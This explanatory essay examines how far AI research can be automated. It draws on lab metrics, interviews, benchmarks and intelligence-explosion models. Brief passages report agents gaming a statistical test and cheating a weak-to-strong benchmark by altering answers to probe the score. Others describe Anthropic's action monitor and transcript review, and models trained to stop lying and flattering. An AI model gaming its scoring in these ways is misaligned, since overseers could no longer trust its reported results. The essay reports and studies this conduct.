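The later tools can change far more, but they all run on general language models, so we cannot tell from their results how much of this added ability depends on broad knowledge.

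People still do much of the work needed to use these tools. AlphaEvolve's users have to build an evaluator before it can start, and Prime Intellect's staff had to write rules that stopped agents from gaming the statistical test.

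## Which tasks make up AI research, and who does them now?

To judge whether a system could do AI research and little else, we need to know what tasks the work involves. O\*NET, the standard catalogue of American jobs, is too coarse for this. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, would cover almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company.

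### Six phases of work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sorts the tasks into six phases. Suppose a team wants its language models to read long documents more cheaply. The project might go like this:

1. Decide: the team picks this problem over others, and its managers set aside chips and people for it.
2. Design: a researcher proposes "sparse attention", in which the model compares each word with only some of the other words, and works out what the code must do.
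3. Build: engineers write the code and collect documents for training and testing.
4. Run: the team trains a model with the new method, watches for trouble and restarts the training when chips fail.
5. Analyse: researchers compare the new model with the old one, and with methods that other laboratories have published.
6. Communicate: they report the result, colleagues comment on it, and the company records whether it will adopt the method.

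Each phase includes several tasks. The Run phase, for example, covers monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. This last task is closer to running a website than to research, so the list describes AI research in the broad sense.

Epoch AI split a task in two wherever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. It made the divisions especially fine where a task needs research judgement, such as deciding whether to try a promising training recipe at larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do that. It then rated how far current AI automates each task:

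| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | People do everything |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
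| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. Even with perfect ratings, we could not tell when progress will take off without also knowing which tasks an AI workforce has to do. Some human tasks may turn out to be unnecessary, and new ones may appear. AI might even make progress in a way that looks nothing like human research, which would make a list of human tasks of little use.

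### What researchers said in 2024

Two years earlier, Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities what their work involved. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it and interpreting the result. Six stressed the importance of planning, but their descriptions suggested that it took much less time than carrying out the plans. All eight, including those in senior roles, spent much of their time on engineering and debugging.

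The researchers disagreed about how much of this work AI would take over within five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate at least half of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic limit. The other four were in between. The optimists have been closest so far. By June 2026, less than two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

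Owen also asked what would change if AI could do two jobs: adding sparse attention to an existing model and testing it, and fixing a timing error in code that runs on AI chips. One researcher thought an AI that could do the first job would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The second researcher worried more about programs that produce wrong numbers without an error message, which give the programmer less to go on than a crash does.

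The researchers named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome: unreliability, poor open-ended planning, difficulty using long documents, shallow reasoning and a lack of new ideas. They did not list ignorance of subjects outside AI, which fits the idea that a research system could have narrow knowledge. The list gives less support to the idea that the system's abilities would be narrow, because reliable planning and deep reasoning are useful in almost any profession.

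### Coding

Coding for AI research means turning an idea into a program that runs correctly on many chips at once, and finding the fault when it doesn't. The work draws on knowledge of operating systems, networks, chip design and statistics. This knowledge is all technical, and much of it is useful throughout the software industry.

Building datasets can require knowledge of subjects outside AI. For example, someone writing a test of medical advice has to know which advice is good. A system that worked only on general training methods could mostly avoid such subjects or use existing datasets.

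AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the shared codebase. By May 2026, that share was over 80 per cent. Anthropic's leaders put it at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Claude has also become better at vague assignments. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another instance of Claude judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this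 would normally take two to three days.

People still review code but cannot keep up with the amount Claude produces. An automated reviewer now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's public website.

An all-AI workforce would still need to write code, though perhaps in a different style. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Agents that work on each other's code also benefit from clarity, but they may not need the layout and comments that help people.

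### Reading the literature

Epoch AI lists studying other people's research under the Analyse phase. A researcher has to find the relevant papers, judge whether the results are sound and guess whether a method that worked on someone else's model will work on their own.

AI has quickly learned to check published results. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives an AI a paper's code and data, which it must rerun to confirm the findings. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

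Judging a new method is harder, as one of Owen's interviewees explained. If an agent tries to implement a method from a paper and reports failure, the method may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake. If the laboratory can't tell which, it could throw away good ideas.

This is the task that benefits most obviously from knowledge beyond AI. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, grew out of ideas from thermodynamics. A researcher who had read only computer science might have missed the connection. However, the task only requires knowing about other fields, not being able to work in them.

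AIs doing research without people would still need to learn from earlier work. They might not need review articles, which save human readers from reading hundreds of papers. Published work could also matter less to a company if its own agents produced most of the new findings and those findings stayed private.

### Planning

Planning happens at several levels, which Anthropic illustrates with the work it gives employees as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button. Later, the engineer might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose how to investigate. The most senior staff decide what a team should build next quarter.

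Claude can plan experiments when people set the goal. In one safety project in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern at another laboratory. It uses Epoch's six phases to classify the tokens (small pieces of text) that OpenAI researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

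The token count alone would be weak evidence, because plans are short. An instruction to train the second design instead of the first takes a few words and can commit thousands of chips for a month. The better evidence is OpenAI's direct statement that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The outside knowledge needed for planning depends on the goal. Choosing between two rules for adjusting a network's weights takes little knowledge outside AI, while deciding which abilities next year's product should have takes some understanding of customers, competitors and the law. A narrow research system could avoid the product decisions if people gave it a fixed goal, such as halving the compute needed for training.

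Planning would matter more in an all-AI laboratory, because agents can propose and start far more projects than the chips can support. With Claude's help, Anthropic's staff already generate many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The next section considers whether choosing well among projects requires general competence.

### Management

Much of a research manager's job exists because the researchers are people. Managers hire staff, train them, settle disputes and try to keep them from leaving. None of this would be necessary in a laboratory staffed by AI, where adding a researcher would mean starting another copy of a program.

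The work would still have to be divided up, and that would be much harder at this scale. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Someone has to decide what each agent works on, keep two of them from running the same expensive experiment, and combine their results. Agents already do part of this by delegating work to other agents.

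Someone also has to stop agents that go wrong. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Human managers could not read even the flagged transcripts, so machines already do most of this supervision.

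Managing agents takes skills more like those needed to schedule jobs on a large computer than those needed to run an office. Knowledge of the research matters a great deal, far more than knowledge of human motivation. However, copies of one model may share blind spots, so a manager built on the same model as its workers could miss their mistakes.

### Communication

Epoch AI uses communication as an example of a human task that might disappear if AIs did the research. Its list of tasks includes writing a memo that summarises the key points of a piece of research. Human researchers need such memos because they cannot read each other's full records, but AIs may have other ways to share what they have learned.

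People at AI companies already ask each other for some kinds of help less often. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI also found fewer requests for help on one of its main support channels, apparently because researchers now ask their coding agents. An Anthropic employee said colleagues now ask each other for fewer small favours, such as "Can you help me get this script running?"

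AIs would still benefit from condensing information. A model can work with only so much text at once, so an agent that takes over a project needs a short record of what earlier agents tried and why it failed. The record could be a table of results or a set of files, and it wouldn't have to hold a human reader's interest.

As long as people set the goals or approve the results, agents also have to explain their work to them. This takes some understanding of what readers know and are likely to misread, a skill that is useful far beyond AI research. A later section covers dealings with chip suppliers, regulators and other outsiders.

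### How much of the job AI does now

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", its term for AI that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

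eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures running time, added up across all the agents working in parallel. It comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, which ten agents could produce in about two and a half hours. In that time they might solve a problem that would take a person a week, or they might all pursue the same dead end, so the figure does not mean that agents do three times as much research as people.

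Agents also need a lot of help. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI research as a whole. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures, on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. The 26 per cent figure that Chan and colleagues cite comes from the first set. To produce it, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and applied Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale.

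Mint reports that Claude reached level 4, "leads", on 26 per cent of the work in August. It was at level 3, "collaborates", or higher on more than 90 per cent, so level 3 alone made up more than 64 per cent. None of the work was at level 5, where an AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution and put it into use without a person. Chan and colleagues date the low starting point to March, but Anthropic's figures place it in February, at under 1 per cent.

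The increase from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may have come from small improvements on many tasks. If AI were just short of level 4 on 25 of 100 equally large tasks, a small improvement on each could raise the share by 25 percentage points. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

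Leading a task is also different from choosing it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes Anthropic's concern that AI will move from collaborating with people to making important decisions, such as which direction research should take. An AI can reach level 4 on Epoch AI's scale for a coding task without making any such decision.

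### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the true gain, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

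In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

In the model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would let researchers do at most twice as much other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that the proportions are not fixed, unless much of the new code is useless.

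Some of the extra code may be padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. At METR, someone might build a tool to draw the links between a project's tasks, or redo an entire statistical analysis to check one number. Writing code with AI can also be fun, which may lead people to do too much of it. Taking all this into account, Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents.

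This gain is in what each researcher produces, but research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. By that rule, if compute stays the same, an eightfold increase in code that makes researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.8, even before any allowance for padding in the code.

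Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

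Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, including how researchers divide their time, since no single measure matches the extent of automation or its effects. Time records would be especially useful for checking Kwa's estimate. If researchers still spend half the day coding, his simplest model is probably about right. If they have moved almost entirely to other work, coding must have become far more than eight times as fast, and the other work now limits their progress.

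The most direct approach is to measure the models that the research produces. METR's autumn study of Anthropic did this using benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. AP reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

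Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, who described only "signs of life" in its ability to make major contributions on its own. Outsiders cannot tell which tasks on Epoch AI's list produced the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

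## Does good research judgement require general competence?

Research judgement is skill at choosing questions, designing decisive experiments and dropping failing lines of work. If this skill comes only with general competence, nobody can build a narrow research system. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. AI research requires choosing problems, judging evidence and inventing methods.
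2. Other hard jobs draw on the same abilities.
3. A system with these abilities could do those other jobs, or quickly learn to.

If all three are true, any system able to do AI research would already be general.

### How strong the argument is

Research takes judgement, but a laboratory can replace part of it with trial and error. Suppose one idea in 20 works. Someone who picks ideas at random will need about 20 experiments to find a success, while someone who can spot half of the bad ideas in advance will need about 10. The ten extra experiments hardly matter if each takes a few minutes on one chip, but they could use up the whole budget if each is a large training run.

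Research judgement draws on some of the same abilities as other hard jobs. A doctor choosing a test and a detective choosing a lead also have to weigh weak evidence and recognise when a theory has failed. But much of an expert's judgement is knowledge of one field. For example, an AI researcher learns that many gains on small models disappear on large ones, but knowing this doesn't help a doctor diagnose a patient.

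The claim that a good researcher could do other hard jobs seems wrong if it refers to what human experts can do today, but more plausible if it refers to what they could learn. Few leading AI researchers could perform surgery or argue a case in court, but many could have trained as surgeons or lawyers instead. They also spent some 20 years before specialising learning from broad experience, including talking to people, reading about many subjects and finding out how often their own plans went wrong.

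A system may need this broad experience to acquire judgement but not to use it, so one trained on every field could still do only AI research. But if good research requires the ability to keep learning unfamiliar things quickly, the system would be general by Drexler's standard, even if it had never learned another job.

### Routine and frontier research

The amount of judgement needed may depend on the kind of research. Some writers on AI forums distinguish routine research, which applies known methods, from frontier research, which needs new ideas. Speeding up training code and using standard methods to teach a model a new skill are both routine. Inventing the transformer was frontier research.

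If general AI needs a new paradigm, this distinction creates a circular problem. The AI we can build soon might automate only routine research, and finding the paradigm would then require people or a more general AI that doesn't exist yet. Some also argue that frontier research requires mastering theories and skills that nobody has taught the researcher. On this view, an AI that could do this could learn almost anything, so the first AI frontier researcher would already be an AGI.

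One reply is that published research contains many ideas that haven't been fully explored. Automated researchers could combine ideas from separate papers or try forgotten ideas on modern chips. This would take a lot of compute, and most attempts would fail, but a few might uncover the new method. Another reply is that routine research can lead to frontier research. An AI that can apply known training methods without help could train new skills into each successor until one had enough to do frontier work.

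Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are a small part of AI research. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never developed good judgement, Anthropic would expect progress to keep compounding, because each person could direct far more work.

This is a reasonable account of recent years, but it doesn't show that routine work could find a new paradigm if the current one stopped improving. Anthropic accepts that the judgement that separates great researchers from competent ones might not come from more compute and data. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University are more sceptical. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect AI to speed up work with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but they don't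 think such work will lead to explosive progress.

### An open-ended test

Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run one of the most direct tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

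The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's behaviour into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when the data changes, so the agent had to design an alarm.

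Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for chips, full internet access and five days, which the organisers extended to six. The organisers also fixed a software bug and asked for clearer rewrites of both papers, but gave no advice about the research.

Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The TabPFN agent had tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

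The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty chip set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also praised the literature searches and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the logs:

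| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Misjudging what good research requires | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Responding uncreatively to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Not starting again | In the TabPFN run, rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course, with more than 100 hours left |
| Managing time and money badly | Spent less than half of the $3,000 |
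| Losing track of instructions | Exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified both papers |

Two of these failures, mismanaging a budget and forgetting instructions, can happen in any long project, so they support the view that research depends on general abilities. Knowing how much data a claim needs is closer to specialist knowledge.

Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents made poor use of this criticism. This suggests that AI may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or just rejects everything.

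Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset to work with, but most of the same failures recurred. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

The study has important limits, most of which it reports. It covers only two questions, and both called for more creativity than much everyday research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Several organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, although they recruited collaborators with other views and released most of the evidence.

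The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested are also no longer the best available. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like these.

### Research with a score

AI does much better when a computer can score each attempt. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the April 2026 Anthropic safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong. This stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

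They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's answers, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If W is 60 per cent, C is 80 per cent and S is 75 per cent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. They also found ways to cheat, such as changing the answer to one test question and seeing whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

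The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another successful method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but the result suggests that a high score on small models may not lead to a useful discovery.

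People still contributed some judgement. The agents did better when people gave each of them a different broad direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar approaches. Wen and colleagues therefore ask whether automated research needs good taste or only needs enough variety.

A follow-up in August casts doubt on both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, such as lying under pressure or flattering the user. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On all seven problems for which people had offered ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average.

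The agents didn't do better when they started from a human idea, even when each agent in a team started from a different one. They also didn't need much variety, since 98 per cent of their methods on flattery used the same basic approach. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts.

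Each attempt took only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so the agents could try many ideas that failed. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because agents could not test hundreds of solutions to them.

A newer test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), limits experiments more tightly. It sets eight AI research problems and allows each attempt 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The model being tested can propose experiments and interpret the results, but a separate AI, the same one in every attempt, writes all the code, to separate skill at designing experiments from skill at programming. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

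Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much less computing a model needs to match a human expert. If the expert reaches a score in 40 hours and the model in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

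The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. A model can match the expert's result much sooner without going on to beat it by much. Still, these findings are good evidence that a leading model can now design experiments better than human experts when someone else has chosen the problem and feedback comes quickly. The shadow evaluations covered work where success has no clear score, but we can't infer from Opus 4.8's results there how Opus 5.5 would do.

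### Choosing what to do next

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well its models make these decisions, using 129 real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

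Anthropic picked these moments because the person had gone wrong, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement overall. On another 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, people would have to go wrong more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to win most comparisons. The judge was also a Claude model, which may prefer suggestions like its own. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because every model faced the same situations.

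*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests similar choices in engineering as well as research. It uses two kinds of question about "forks", points where a project could go in more than one direction. For research forks, fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged about 51 per cent on both kinds of question. For engineering forks, they averaged 58 per cent on one kind and 36 per cent on the other. Research choices were therefore not consistently harder than engineering ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that research takes a special kind of judgement that AI lacks.

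Two studies from November compare AI's ideas with those of human researchers. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models chose which direction a line of research should take next. They often disagreed with the original researchers, and many of these preferences stayed the same when the options were reordered. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of AI research. The models were much better at finding the directions that people went on to pursue than at finding the specific approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them close to the human level.

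This resembles the shadow evaluations, in which the agents began with sensible hypotheses but could not turn them into good studies. However, both November studies use human choices as the standard, so a model with a better idea than the human researchers would lose marks for it.

Running the proposed experiments avoids this problem. *rTaste* (2026) has a model read a recent paper, propose five cheap experiments and predict their results, then runs the experiments to check the predictions. Two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed most of the experiments judged both non-obvious and beyond the scope of the original paper. This suggests that newer models are more original, although language models audited the results.

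### Training judgement on its own

Nearly all these tests used general models with no special training in research judgement. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 could handle the engineering and the literature but still misjudged the research, so broad ability was not enough for good judgement. The evaluations don't show whether broad ability is necessary. Testing that would require training judgement separately and seeing what else the model needs.

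*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from published papers had worked better. One pair, for example, might be two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right about 52 per cent of the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that searched older papers, it was right 77 per cent of the time on pairs that included newer ideas.

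The AI system's lead over people shrinks when it is compared with the best experts. On 45 of the harder pairs, the system got 29 right, while panels of five experts, deciding by vote, got 22. Using only the best expert's answers on each topic would have raised the human score to 27. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on a small set of unpublished ideas, so it was not just remembering published results.

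This is a very narrow form of judgement. The system compares two ideas that people have already described, and it does not have to invent them, notice that both are bad or decide when to give up. Even so, training on 6,000 examples of research results greatly improved its judgement, without extra training in law, medicine or conversation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters.

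The starting model mattered too. The same training raised GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45 to about 54 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better in general and knows more about recent AI research. A specialist could have the newer knowledge too, but if better reasoning made the difference, research judgement may depend on an ability that is useful in almost every job. The comparison cannot separate the two effects because GPT-4.1 had both advantages.

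*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) offers some evidence that judgement is partly general. It describes models trained to judge which research ideas would have more impact, as measured by citations. Larger models learned this better, and the skill carried over to scientific fields outside the training data. A system trained to judge AI research might therefore also become a reasonably good judge of biology research. But citations partly measure popularity, and a biologist's job requires much more than judging which papers will matter.

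## Would the system need robots or the power to persuade people?

However good its judgement, an AI researcher depends on people to make its chips, power and repair the buildings that house them, and approve its budget. It can write code, design experiments and generate synthetic training data using software alone, but it would need people or robots to install a chip, and a permit to start building a data centre.

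A system that only has to find better algorithms doesn't need robots or the power to persuade people, as long as people maintain the data centres and its developer wants the work done. If progress also requires many more chips, somebody has to build them, and many more people have to agree to that.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software feedback loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using models. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, taking over the mental work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories. The times and probabilities below are the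 paper's estimates.

| Loop | Work that needs hands | Whose cooperation it needs | Time for one turn | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Upkeep of existing data centres | The AI developer | About three months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Laboratory experiments, changes to factories | Chip companies in several countries | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, building and running factories | Suppliers, landowners and governments | Years | About 80% |

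The software loop takes about three months because that is roughly how long developers need to train a new leading model. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Each probability assumes that AI has already taken over all the work in that loop. The 80 per cent is therefore the chance that progress would keep accelerating if robots ran chip factories, not the chance that they will run them. The authors say the true chances are lower because the estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

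Chip production scores highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Raw materials could run short, but new methods have more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The estimate for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which doubling all the inputs to chip research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which gives an r of about 3. It doubles this to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train smarter AI researchers, then lowers it to about 4 because the easy discoveries run out. Some experts believe that current chip technology is near its limits, but even allowing for this, Forethought expects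 r to stay comfortably above 1. Forethought describes all of these estimates as rough.

On its own, a narrow research system could run only the software loop, which Forethought considers the least likely of the three to keep accelerating. The next section examines whether it could. If it couldn't, the other loops could still help, because Forethought adds the loops' r values together. For example, a software loop with an r of 0.7 would slow down on its own, but adding a chip technology loop with an r of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.2, enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops.

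Chip technology would be harder for a narrow system to improve. Davidson and colleagues call this work virtual because AI could do the thinking without robots, but people would still have to run the experiments. Much of the knowledge also passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have few records of it to train on. These companies are spread across countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and an AI developer can automate its own research without their help.

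### Keeping the data centres running

The software loop needs no robots because a better algorithm is only information, which a developer can copy onto chips that are already installed.

The repair work doesn't grow as the research speeds up, either. A crew that looks after 100,000 chips has the same job whether those chips run a mediocre AI researcher or a brilliant one, so the research can speed up a hundredfold without more technicians. Reviewing results is different, because that work grows as the AI produces more of them.

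The crew can also be fairly small. Data centres employ few long-term staff on site because companies handle much of the management remotely, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Software can also work around some faults, such as a failed network link, until someone replaces the link. The Deep View's *OpenAI rewires the path to more compute* describes a network protocol that sends data around failed links so that training can continue.

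If people stopped doing this work, a power cut would halt the research at once, and chips without cooling would soon have to shut down. Other losses would be gradual. If 1 per cent of the remaining chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, about 89 per cent would still work after a year and 55 per cent after five years. Better algorithms could make up for losses like these for a while, but broken equipment such as an electrical transformer would still need physical repair.

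### Reporting to an employer and winning over opponents

An AI that does research has to report its results, but it doesn't need to be good at winning people over. Its employer wants the results and can rerun the experiment if a claim seems doubtful.

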